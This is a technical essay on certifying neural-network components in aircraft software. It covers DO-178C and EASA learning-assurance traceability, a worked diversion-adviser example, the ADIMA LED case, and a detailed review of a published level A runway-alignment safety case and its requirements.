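Dmitriev and colleagues proposed a workflow in which the software team treats the finished network as its low-level requirements and the text requirements that guided the training as its high-level requirements. They borrowed the idea from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for projects in which programmers work from a design model as well as from text. DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at level D.

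At level D, the team has to check that the text requirements are accurate and consistent, and test that the program meets them on the aircraft's computer with normal and abnormal inputs. It can do all this without looking inside the network.

At level C, the objectives for low-level requirements apply too. The team can show fairly easily that the code matches the network, because both consist of the same arithmetic. But it must also show that the network matches the text requirements, which no reviewer can do by reading weights. Dmitriev and colleagues think that running the network on test data could meet some of these objectives, much as simulation does for a conventional design model, but they accept that it doesn't restore traceability. They also rule out storing the weights as a configuration table. DO-178C allows such tables if the developer verifies all program behaviour that results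 from their contents, but this is impractical for a table as large as a large network would need.

Christensen and colleagues cite a follow-up, *Runway sign classifier: A DAL C certifiable machine learning system*, whose title describes a system certifiable to a higher level, C. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) addresses low-criticality applications and examines automating part of the certification work.

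The FAA has meanwhile agreed to a method for an industrial project at level D. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed too much computing. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the data and training procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then recorded the agreed method in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle novel questions project by project. Cofer works for Collins, so this is an insider's account, and it covers the agreement rather than experience in service. The case is also favourable because the old algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input, a reference the adviser lacks.

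### A replacement chain

Above level D, engineers need a way to trace requirements without linking them directly to the weights. They can connect a requirement to the data and procedure that produced the weights, and to tests of the trained model. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes this as a path from high-level requirements to requirements on data and performance, with the data taking the place of low-level requirements.

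The table follows one of the adviser's requirements along this path, starting from the hazard of a misleading ranking after a fault has lengthened the landing distance. The runway margin is the runway length divided by that landing distance.

| Link | Entry for the adviser | What a reviewer can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement | An airport with a runway margin under 1.4 shall not appear first if another on the list has 1.4 or more | The requirement addresses the hazard | Whether 1.4 is enough |
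| Constituent requirement | The ranking model shall make this error in at most 1 of 2,000 uses | The number follows from the error budget | Whether the monitor really catches nine errors in ten |
| Model and data requirements | The model shall receive runway length and landing distance as inputs. At least 15% of cases shall involve a braking fault. All cases from one flight shall stay in one data set | The model gets the information it needs for this requirement | Whether 15% is enough, and whether some other factor matters |
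| Data-set version | Version 7: 40,000 training cases, 5,000 tuning cases, 6,000 test cases | These are the files the team checked, and they meet the data requirements | Whether they resemble future diversions |
| Training run | Run 31: program version, settings, random starting weights, computer | Another engineer can repeat the run | Why it produced these weights |
| Trained model | File 31, frozen | The file came from run 31 | Everything about its quality |
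| Deployed implementation | Build 9, with the weights rounded to 16 bits | On the test cases, every score is within 0.001 of the trained model's score | Differences on other inputs |
| Test evidence | 6,000 test cases on the aircraft's computer, no dangerous error | At most 1 error in 2,000 uses, with 95% confidence, if the cases are representative | Situations too rare to appear among the cases |

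The entries for the training run and the trained model are only records. A reviewer can use them to check that the test report concerns the model in the aircraft and not an earlier version, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a record accompanied by a verifiable statement of fact. "File 31 came from run 31" is such a statement, but it doesn't show whether the model performs well.

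The value of the test depends on the rule about keeping flights together. Suppose the developers make ten cases from each flight by varying the fuel and wind, and a program assigns each case at random, with 80% going to training. For any given test case, the chance that none of the other nine cases from its flight is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Practically every test case would have a near copy in the training set, and the model could pass the test by memorizing training cases.

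Correct data can still be unsuitable. Vidot and colleagues list properties such as accuracy, consistency and timeliness, which for the adviser would include correct runway lengths and up-to-date hospital entries. A data set could have all three properties and still come entirely from summer flights. Checking them therefore doesn't establish whether the data fairly represent what the model has to learn, which is harder to determine.

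In conventional projects, a developer must qualify a tool, meaning show that it is trustworthy, if it replaces part of the prescribed work and nobody checks its output. Luettig and colleagues point out that this rule works poorly for data tools. Nobody will check by hand whether a script sorted 51,000 diversion cases correctly, so the team would have to write a second program to check the first, and then qualify the second.

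Rounding the weights makes the model fit a smaller computer but also changes the scores. If each score changes by at most 0.001, the gap between two airports' scores changes by at most 0.002, so two airports can swap ranks only if their scores were less than 0.002 apart. The adviser's display marks airports as equal when their scores differ by less than 0.01, so on the test cases the crew would never see a reversal presented as a real difference. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) is about this step, and *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) lists verifiable preservation of a model's meaning as a certification need for chips that run neural networks.

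### How EASA and the draft ED-324 arrange the links

EASA calls its version of this work learning assurance. It aims to establish adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, so that the constituent performs as required and handles new or disturbed inputs.

Going by the account of Bezzecchi and colleagues, several of the objectives correspond to rows in the adviser's table. DM-07 and DM-08 concern the quality and verification of data. LM-02 and LM-05 concern performance measures and tests on independent data. LM-03 requires the applicant to identify the training environment, and to qualify it if the argument relies on it. LM-06 requires the applicant to document every transformation between the trained and the installed model and show that it does no harm.

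LM-04 asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs. In the notation Vidot and colleagues use, r is the true error rate, r̂ the rate on the training cases, and the aim is a guarantee of the form

P(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with the number of cases. The simplest textbook version counts all the models that training could have produced. With 20,000 weights of 16 bits each, there are 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. For 40,000 independent training cases and 95% confidence,

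ε = √((320,000 × ln 2 + ln 40) ÷ 80,000) ≈ 1.67

An error rate can't exceed 1, so this guarantee is useless. Vidot and colleagues point to sharper methods, and EASA's MLEAP project investigated practical ones. For now, the 6,000 fresh test cases give the adviser's engineers a much more useful limit than any calculation from the training data.

The draft ED-324 arranges the work as a W. In the first V, developers define the constituent's requirements, manage the data, design and train the model, and verify it. In the second, they implement the model and integrate it into the aircraft's software and hardware. Stopping between the two Vs is useful because a team that finds a bad ranking there can still tell whether training or rounding caused it. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers can't verify that the installed model still behaves like the trained one by checking individual software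 or hardware items, so they have to check after integration.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the safety effect at system level determines which of the draft's objectives apply and which records the developer needs. The committee also treats a deployed model like ordinary software in that it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, though a qualified model may have open problem reports.

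Initially, EASA will not accept machine-learning constituents with items at level A or B, and it does not allow a lower level merely because the learned part sits inside a larger system. The engineers have put the adviser's model at level C because a level B monitor guards it. They would have to persuade EASA that relying on this monitor is different from lowering the level merely because the model is part of a larger system.

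### The Overarching Properties

An applicant can also propose a different kind of argument altogether. A working group that collaborated with NASA and the FAA reduced approval to three properties, which Luettig and colleagues quote:

- **Intent:** the behaviour the developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
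- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The applicant splits each property into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The applicant can then use evidence that suits the particular system, but the authority has to accept the method first.

For ordinary software, engineers can work on Innocuity by looking for code that traces to no requirement. If they find a leftover test routine in the cabin-pressure program, they delete it or show that it can't run. In a network, the same weights that help the adviser put a long runway first may also produce its preference for maintenance bases, so engineers have no separate unrequired part to inspect or delete. They have to look for unrequired behaviour instead, and they can't know when they have found it all.

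### What ADIMA revealed

Luettig and colleagues tried both EASA's process and the Overarching Properties on ADIMA, a small system that identifies devices plugged into a computer shared by several aircraft systems. The computer applies a series of currents, records the voltages, and passes the resulting curve to a neural network. The test devices were LEDs in four colours. The function would need level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting. ADIMA doesn't assist a crew, but it is simple enough that we can see where its errors come from.

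The team measured 20 LEDs of each colour 20 times, which gave 1,600 curves. One network, the classifier, identifies the LED's colour from its curve. Another, an autoencoder, compresses the curve to two numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar curves well, so a large error suggests that something unfamiliar is plugged in. The error was typically about 0.00006 for a healthy LED, 0.1 for an unknown device and 10 for an empty socket.

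The classifier scored perfectly on the training and validation data. The team drew both sets at random from the same 1,600 curves, so if it split them curve by curve, nearly every LED appeared in both sets and the score means little. When given motors or empty sockets, the classifier was wrong every time, usually with 100% confidence, but the autoencoder caught those cases.

But it didn't catch a green LED of a different type, which turned up in data collected to test the effect of temperature. This LED behaves electrically like a blue one, so the classifier can't tell them apart from the curve, and the autoencoder treats its curve as normal for a blue LED. More training wouldn't help, because the same curve would have two labels. The input doesn't contain the colour, so the fault lies in the requirement to identify colours from voltages, or in the list of LEDs the system is supposed to handle.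 One colleague had gathered the training data and another the test data, but the problem turned up in data collected by a third person. This is a good reason to have somebody else collect part of the data.

Another problem in ADIMA is that one requirement links to test results that seem to contradict it. The requirement sets limits for judging an LED's health, apparently 5% false positives and less than 1% false negatives. In the tests, the autoencoder classified 14% of new LEDs as aged and 16.5% of aged LEDs as new. Luettig and colleagues consider this acceptable because aged LEDs still light up. They may be right, but then the requirement has to define which mistakes count.

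The comparison with EASA's objectives showed that 13 were not covered. Some concern plans and procedures outside the project's scope, and seven don't apply at level D. Those seven include DM-08, LM-03 and LM-04, so the emergency lighting, at level A, would still need evidence that the data suit the task and that the model generalises. The team says it lacks reliable methods for DM-08 in particular. It also found that the number of objectives hardly varies with the assurance level, and that levels A and B have the same objectives. EASA's guidance also didn't fit the system well, because ADIMA acts without a crew and the team placed it in Level 3, which Issue 02 doesn't cover.

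The argument from the Overarching Properties showed more clearly what was wrong. The team marked its defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim despite the evidence for it. Nobody could show that the list of operating conditions was complete or that the data represented them. There was no accepted measure of how much testing was enough, and no way to tell whether the team had considered every source of unintended behaviour. EASA's list shows which objective is unmet and the argument shows which conclusion fails as a result, but neither supplies the missing method.

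ADIMA also stores its weights as a configuration table, the option that Dmitriev and colleagues rejected. Its networks are tiny, but the team still did not verify all the behaviour that results from the table.

### Changing the data source

Suppose the adviser's database supplier is replaced after approval. At one airport, aircraft may not touch down on the first 300 metres of a 2,400-metre runway. The old database gave the length available for landing, 2,100 metres, while the new one gives the full paved length. For an aircraft with a braking fault that needs 1,550 metres, the margins are

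2,100 ÷ 1,550 ≈ 1.35 and 2,400 ÷ 1,550 ≈ 1.55

The true margin is below the limit of 1.4, but the margin calculated from the new database is above it. Although the model's weights and the code haven't changed, the model may now rank this airport first, and the monitor will accept it because it reads the same database.

The engineers have to reopen the data requirement, because it never defined "runway length", and the error budget, because one bad entry now defeats both the model and its monitor. If the new database also contains the available length, they can use that field and compare it with the old value for every airport. If all the values agree, the data set, training run and weights can stay as they are, and only the tests of the complete adviser need repeating. If the field is missing, they need another source for the available length, because retraining the model on paved lengths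 would only teach it to use the wrong quantity.

A new processor would raise the same kind of question at a later step. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance requires an impact analysis for any change to the platform that runs the model, and that the earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically.

### Retraining after a year in service

Crews reject the first airport the adviser suggests in seven of 11 winter diversions with a braking fault, compared with about one in ten other diversions. An analyst reviews the seven cases and finds slush on the runway in each.

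The conventional software allows for slush when it calculates the landing distance. Captains also dislike slush for other reasons, such as poor steering in a crosswind, but the model could not learn this because the data requirement listed only "dry" and "wet", and the data team had filed slush under "wet". Without the trace from model to data set to data requirement, an engineer might have added more winter flights to the training data and left slush under "wet".

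The correction therefore starts with the operational design domain and the data requirement, then continues through data version 8, training run 32, a new model, a new build and new tests. In conventional software, the engineers could use traces to limit retesting to the functions they had changed. Retraining can change all 20,000 weights, and nobody can trace those weights to individual requirements, so the engineers have to retest every requirement on the model, including the one about maintenance bases. Every later change takes more work for the same reason.

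The engineers should also compare the old and new models case by case. Both may pass with no dangerous errors in 6,000 cases, but the new model may rank a different airport first in 420 of them. Captains need to review a sample of those 420 because the pass mark does not measure these differences.

Learned models benefit from regular updates, but Luettig and colleagues describe recertification as slow and costly, and they want standards that provide for continuous recertification. Until such standards exist, the airline might prefer a cheaper repair, such as having the input filter withhold the ranking whenever a candidate airport reports slush. This would change ordinary software and leave the model alone, but crews would lose the adviser on days when it could help them.

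EASA expects applicants to record data in service for monitoring, continuous safety assessment and accident investigation. CAPA reports that the plan for the traffic detector awaiting approval also includes continuous safety assessment. The adviser's records will be useful for finding patterns but not for confirming the error rate, because at about 600 uses a year across the fleet of 100 aircraft, the permitted limit is fewer than one dangerous ranking every three years. Rejections are much easier to notice than mistakes the crew accepted, so analysts should also examine a sample of accepted recommendations.

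### Complete paperwork, unexplained behaviour

Every entry in the adviser's table could be true of a model that is biased toward maintenance bases. The table's requirement concerns runway margins, and a model can meet it while still sending sick passengers to the airline's maintenance bases. A sceptic may fairly ask what purpose the records serve.

The FAA is similarly worried, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, that the draft ED-324 emphasises how developers build a model more than how the finished model behaves. The agency wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. These characteristics include the expected error on new inputs, the statistical confidence in that figure, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and behaviour outside the operating conditions. For the adviser, a sensitivity test might change the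 fuel by 1% and record how often the first airport changes.

Such measurements don't explain the model either. To find out whether maintenance bases influence a medical ranking, the engineers have to swap the bases in the input and see whether the ranking changes, as the test for that requirement does. The result is reliable for the cases they try, but they discover an influence this way only if somebody thinks to test for it. EASA expects developers to explain a model's behaviour as far as they can and to add safety measures where they can't. For the adviser, those measures are the level B monitor and the pilots' own checks.

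The objection is therefore correct about what the records can prove, but the team still needs them. They tie each test result to a particular model, and the analyst used them to trace seven rejected airports to a missing word in a data requirement. For a level C model behind an independent monitor, records and behavioural tests together may be enough. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, where behaviour that nobody thought to test for could contribute to the loss of an aircraft.

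## A published runway-alignment case examined

The diversion adviser's model can stay at level C because conventional software and two pilots check its advice. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) considers a neural network at level A whose output steers an aircraft along a runway, possibly with no human supervision. The researchers work for GE, and the FAA sponsored their study, but the report is not FAA policy.

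The system is hypothetical. The researchers picked it from four candidates using a scoring scheme that weighted publishability at 9, safety criticality at 1 and the maturity of existing verification evidence at 0. They then assumed that it needed level A, to test their method of argument on a demanding case. They present it as research, so it would be unfair to fault it for being unfinished. It is still worth reviewing closely, because a reader can check the data, hazards and requirements against one another.

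### From the cameras to the steering

AI-Assisted Autonomous Runway Alignment (AARA) is designed to point an aircraft's nose along the runway centreline after touchdown, while the aircraft slows to a stop. One reason for such a system is pilot incapacitation, for which the researchers cite the 2005 Helios Airways flight, whose crew lost consciousness after the cabin failed to pressurise.

Three cameras, on the nose and on each wing, photograph the runway and shrink the images. Each camera feeds its own runway perception subsystem, which contains an input filter and a trained network. The filter blocks images that differ too much from the training data. From each image that passes, the network calculates the crosstrack position d (the aircraft's distance in metres from the centreline) and the heading angle θ, in degrees, between the aircraft and the centreline. The flight management system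 calculates a correction from the three pairs of numbers and sends it to the autopilot, which carries it out.

In one version a human can override the autopilot, and in the other nobody can. The researchers consider a failure potentially catastrophic in both.

### Six failure conditions

| Where | Failure condition | Cause or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
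| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft can't land safely |
| Perception | Loss of correction data from all three subsystems | The flight management system may not find the path |
| Perception | Hazardously misleading correction from the combined set | The flight management system may follow a wrong path |
| Network | Robustness failure | Ordinary noise or distortion, missing from the training data, leads to a wrong output |
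| Network | Input outside the training distribution | The filter blocks the image, so the network gives no output |

The table contains two chains of events. In the first, a slightly distorted image causes the network to estimate the aircraft's position incorrectly, the error reaches the flight management system through the combined data, and the autopilot steers the wrong way. In the second, somebody recalibrates a camera, the filter no longer recognises the images, the data stop, and nothing steers the aircraft. The researchers class all six conditions as catastrophic.

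They also count a wrong answer to an ordinary image as a failure condition if it can contribute to a failure condition at a higher level. Developers expect a network to make such mistakes occasionally, and some would call that acceptable behaviour, but the stricter definition is right for a level A function.

Paul and colleagues state that the list is not exhaustive. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which analyses a similar taxiing system, gives worn or hidden centreline markings as an example of a cause missing from the list. There is then no line to follow, even if the image is sharp and the network is working normally.

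### Images from one runway

*NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) provides the images that the GE researchers use. They come from a flight simulator in which a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan moves along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. A virtual camera on the right wing takes one picture a second. The network is trained on 179,327 images and tested on 26,396, divided fairly evenly among morning, afternoon, overcast and night.

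In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) devised the procedure for shrinking the picture before the network receives it. A program crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to grey, and divides it into 128 squares of 256 pixels each. It keeps one number per square, the average of the 16 brightest pixels, and then shifts all the numbers so that their mean is 0.5. The result is an image 8 pixels high and 16 wide. A network that takes this image as input needs at most about 2,300 weights, so the difficulty of this case does not come from the network's size.

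Keeping the brightest pixels preserves white paint on dark asphalt, but it would also preserve patches of snow and reflections in puddles. The GE approach assigns this step to the camera units, which engineers would verify separately, for example under the existing standards. A tester could easily show that the program averages the right pixels. Someone would still have to show that a centreline half covered by snow is recognisable afterwards, which is a question about the network's operating conditions as much as about the camera's software.

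The GE report compares five versions of the network. Each figure below is the average squared error, or loss, on the test images for one condition.

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

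The researchers chose the version in the last row. They take its results as a sign that it generalises across conditions, even though its loss is four to six times as high at night as by day. But this version was trained on all four conditions. The first three rows are a better guide to how the network performs in conditions missing from its training data, and there the loss at night is between 69 and 103. The training data also lacked fog, rain, snow and every other runway.

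The four categories also mix two factors, time of day and cloud cover. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), which uses the same simulated runway, varies them separately, giving six combinations, including an overcast night.

### What a loss of 15.7 means for steering

The night-time loss of 15.7 adds lateral and heading errors together. A lateral error of 1 metre contributes 1, and so does a heading error of 1 degree. The square root of the loss, about 4, is therefore not the network's error in metres.

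The effect on the aircraft depends on the steering law. The GE report gives none, but Julian and colleagues used this one for taxiing:

rudder command = 0.015 × d + 0.008 × θ

Suppose the network always overstates d by a metres and θ by b degrees. The aircraft settles on a straight path when it is parallel to the centreline and the rudder command is zero:

0.015 × (d + a) + 0.008 × b = 0, so d = −(a + 0.53 × b)

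| Lateral error a | Heading error b | Loss, as the sum of squares | Distance from the centreline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.97 m | 0° | 15.8 | 4.0 m |
| 0 m | 3.97° | 15.8 | 2.1 m |
| 2 m | 3.43° | 15.8 | 3.8 m |
| 2 m | −3.43° | 15.8 | 0.2 m |

The loss is the same in all four rows, but the aircraft ends up between 20 centimetres and 4 metres from the centreline. In the last row, the two errors almost cancel. The GE report is unclear about whether the loss is the sum or the average of the two squared errors. If it is the average, each error could be 1.4 times as large.

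Real errors vary from image to image, so the table doesn't predict where the aircraft would go at night. It does show that engineers can't derive a safe distance from the runway edge by setting a limit on this loss. To do that, they need separate error figures for position and heading, the direction of each error, and how long the errors persist.

### Reviewing the four requirements

| Label | Applies to | Content |
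|---|---|---|
| Sys-Req-01 | Perception subsystem | During approach and landing, calculate the angle between the centrelines of aircraft and runway |
| HLR-Req-01 | Network | Calculate the same angle whenever a filtered image arrives |
| LLR-Req-01 | Training data | Include augmented images that cover all known, non-adversarial variations able to affect the output in foreseeable conditions |
| FMS-Sys-01 | Flight management system | Announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for 10 cycles in a row |

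The researchers call the training-data requirement notional and put its quality outside the scope of their study. The objections below are an assessor's, not theirs.

Sys-Req-01 covers heading but not lateral position. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) defines alignment as being parallel to the centreline and within a specified distance of it, yet an aircraft rolling through the grass parallel to the runway would satisfy the requirement. The network does calculate d, but a reviewer could not trace that output to any requirement. Sys-Req-01 also has no tolerance, so a tester could not fail a network that was 40 degrees out.

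The flight phase is wrong as well. By the GE report's own definitions, the approach ends when the landing flare begins, while the aircraft is still in the air. But the task begins after touchdown, and the images show an aircraft moving along the ground. Either the requirement should not mention the approach, or the data are missing a phase of flight.

HLR-Req-01 applies only when the network receives a filtered image. If the filter blocked every image, the network would meet this requirement without doing anything, but the subsystem would violate Sys-Req-01. None of the four requirements applies to the filter.

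This gap is serious because filtering can cause one of the failure conditions that the system is supposed to avoid. In heavy rain at night, all three filters may block their images at once, leaving the aircraft without steering data. A more permissive filter would let the images through, but the network might then steer the aircraft off the runway. Both outcomes are catastrophic for AARA, whereas withholding the diversion adviser's output is a reasonable precaution because losing the adviser is minor. AARA's filter engineers therefore need one limit on how many strange images the filter lets through and another on how many usable images it blocks.

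**LLR-Req-01** constrains the training data but not the result of training. A team could comply by including every variation it knows of, even if the trained network still misjudges half of them. "All known" also depends on who is asked. The GE report doesn't describe any augmentation of the 179,327 images, so the example network has apparently not met this requirement yet.

**FMS-Sys-01** is supposed to catch the errors that get through. It doesn't define "disagree", and three continuous measurements practically never match exactly. Nor does it define the length of a cycle. A Grand Caravan might touch down at about 60 knots, or 31 metres a second. If its heading is 2 degrees off, it moves sideways by

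31 × sin 2° ≈ 1.1 metres a second

The requirement permits both one cycle per second, the rate at which the simulator took its pictures, and 30 cycles per second. At the slower rate, the alarm would come after 10 seconds and about 11 metres of sideways movement. Several studies of this simulated runway count the aircraft as off the runway at 10 metres from the centreline. At the faster rate, the alarm would come after a third of a second and less than 40 centimetres of sideways movement.

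Announcing a failure also does nothing in the version without a pilot, because nobody is there to react. And no alarm is raised if two or all three subsystems agree on a wrong answer. This common-mode failure is likely because the subsystems receive images of the same dark runway at the same moment, and they may also contain the same network. The training images all come from the right wing, and the GE report has no data for the nose or left-wing camera, where the centreline appears in a different place in the image.

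The researchers also encoded the requirements in a formal language so that a computer can follow the links between hazards, requirements and parts. The encoding stores each requirement as an English sentence with labels attached, and a computer can't detect from the labels that a sentence lacks a tolerance. The encoding also mistakenly gives the input filter the same identifier as the network, so a program that looks up evidence by identifier could attribute tests of the network to the filter.

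### Two requirements rewritten

The limits in these rewritten requirements are invented. Suppose the aircraft may settle at most 2 metres from the centreline. With the steering law above, constant errors of 1 metre and 1.5 degrees would put it 1 + 0.53 × 1.5 = 1.8 metres away. A replacement for Sys-Req-01 could then read:

- *From touchdown until the aircraft slows to 5 metres a second, the perception subsystems together shall supply lateral position within 1 metre and heading within 1.5 degrees of the true values, 20 times a second.*
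- *The probability that they exceed either limit for more than 0.5 seconds, without marking the values as invalid, shall be below 10⁻¹⁰ per landing.*
- *The probability that they supply no valid values for more than 0.5 seconds shall be below 10⁻¹⁰ per landing.*

The third part rules out a system that avoids errors by marking everything as invalid. 10⁻¹⁰ is a tenth of the allowance for one catastrophic failure condition, which leaves the rest for the flight management system, the autopilot and the wiring.

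FMS-Sys-01 needs a definition of disagreement, a time limit and an action. Two subsystems that both meet the new limits can differ by up to 2 metres and 3 degrees, if one errs to the left and the other to the right, so a smaller threshold would trigger false alarms:

- *If no two subsystems agree within 2 metres and 3 degrees for 0.2 seconds, the flight management system shall stop using all three within a further 0.1 seconds, steer by an independent source and alert any pilot on board.*
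- *It shall do the same if the values on which they agree differ from the independent source by more than 3 metres for 0.2 seconds.*

In the 0.3 seconds this takes, an aircraft that is 2 degrees off course moves about 30 centimetres sideways.

The second part deals with subsystems that agree on a wrong answer, but it requires a source that doesn't depend on the same kind of network. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes such a demonstration, in which several different monitors built on conventional algorithms guard a network that steers by the centreline. The same presentation raises the question of whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. At a large airport, the independent source could be the radio beam that already guides automatic landings. But if that beam is good enough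 to steer by, the airline may wonder why it needs the cameras. The cameras would be most useful at a small airfield without a beam, where an independent source is hardest to find.

### How the arguments use downstream requirements

The GE researchers base their safety case on the three Overarching Properties: Intent (the requirements capture what people want), Correctness (the product meets them) and Innocuity (nothing else in the product does unacceptable harm). *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) had presented the first version of the arguments, developed for a level D example, a backup power supply for flight data recorders.

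| Argument | Main premises | An assessor's view of AARA |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements cover all the stakeholders' constraints and are verifiable. The training data contain no malicious samples. Something handles abnormal inputs | Lateral position and tolerances are missing, and the filter has no requirement |
| Correctness | The network comes from the intended data. The qualification data represent the operating conditions. The component meets its requirements | The data represent one simulated runway |
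| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition, and requirements mitigate each one | The list is incomplete, and the alarm misses shared errors |

For the power supply, the researchers left out the premises about malicious samples and the intended data because conventional level D software needs no comparable checks, but both premises would apply at level A.

The researchers argue for Innocuity by contradiction because nobody can identify the part of a network that no requirement calls for. If the assessment has found every way the component could contribute to unacceptable harm, and requirements mitigate all of them, then no part of the component can cause such harm.

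In the 2023 version, the component's own requirements had to mitigate failure conditions on their own. AARA showed that this doesn't work at level A. Suppose there is only the right-wing camera, and its network produces a wrong output for an ordinary image. The subsystem has no information about the runway beyond what the network learned, so it can't detect the error. A downstream component has to detect it, so the researchers now allow requirements on that component, here the flight management system, to mitigate a failure condition too. This is why FMS-Sys-01 and the three cameras exist.

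The change is sensible because it lets engineers put a protection where it can work, but it also makes a level A claim depend heavily on a requirement for somebody else's equipment. To establish Innocuity, the applicant has to show only that sufficient downstream requirements exist. The flight management system's own approval covers whether it meets them. The flight management team could implement FMS-Sys-01 correctly and pass every test, and the aircraft could still follow three networks that are wrong in the same way. An assessor would have to check whether the requirement is sufficient as part of the Innocuity argument, because nobody will check it later.

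The other premise is harder to satisfy. Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove mathematically that an assessment has found all the failure conditions of such a system. They also expect the operating conditions to be unbounded for most practical purposes. Their list of failure conditions is, by their own account, incomplete, so the argument for AARA remains a partly completed template.

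### The missing evidence

The test images can't show that the failure rate is anywhere near the target. Even if all 26,396 images were independent and none had produced a dangerous error, the engineers could claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per image. Cubing that figure for three subsystems gives 1.5 × 10⁻¹², but this is valid only if the subsystems' errors are independent. How to assign a failure probability to a network is one of the questions the researchers leave open.

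Their method also calls for qualification data that the developers have neither used nor seen, but the test images come from the same collection as the training images. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, a 2020 study of a similar network, shows how a project could get some of that independence. Boeing gave the network to a team at Berkeley without describing the training images, so the testers didn't know where its gaps might be.

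The largest gap in the GE report is that it does not test how the controller steers a moving aircraft. An error in one image changes the steering, which changes the next image, so *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) states its safety properties for the whole loop. The aircraft must not leave the runway, and the controller must guide it towards the centre.

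Earlier work on the same simulated runway suggests that small, targeted changes to the images could steer the aircraft off course. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations with their own network, at a speed of 5 metres a second and at times between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was 0.29 metres from the centreline on average and never more than about 1 metre. They then searched for the small image changes that would do the most harm. Changing each of the 128 pixels by at most 2.8% of the brightness range pushed the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 seconds. Random changes of up to 3.5% never moved it more than 5 metres from the centreline, so a test with random noise would have missed the problem.

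The search also found that the network was easiest to mislead when the aircraft crossed the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes. LLR-Req-01 leaves adversarial variations out of the training data, which may be reasonable if nobody is trying to deceive the aircraft. An assessor should still ask for adversarial testing, because it can expose faults that skid marks or puddles might trigger.

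Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, looked for dangerous starting positions instead. They divided lateral position, distance along the runway and heading into 101 steps each, and used the simulator to produce an image for each of the 1,030,301 combinations. From the network's responses, they calculated which starting positions would eventually take the aircraft off the runway. They repeated the calculation for a hypothetical network that makes no errors, so that they could attribute any additional dangerous positions to the real network's vision errors.

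These additional positions lay mostly near the runway's edges. An aircraft there that points away from the centre has little of the runway in view, and the network's estimates become poor just when the aircraft has the least room to recover. These studies were all done at taxiing speed. At 31 metres a second, the aircraft covers in one second the distance that took six seconds in these studies, and the GE report contains no data on how the network would perform at that speed.
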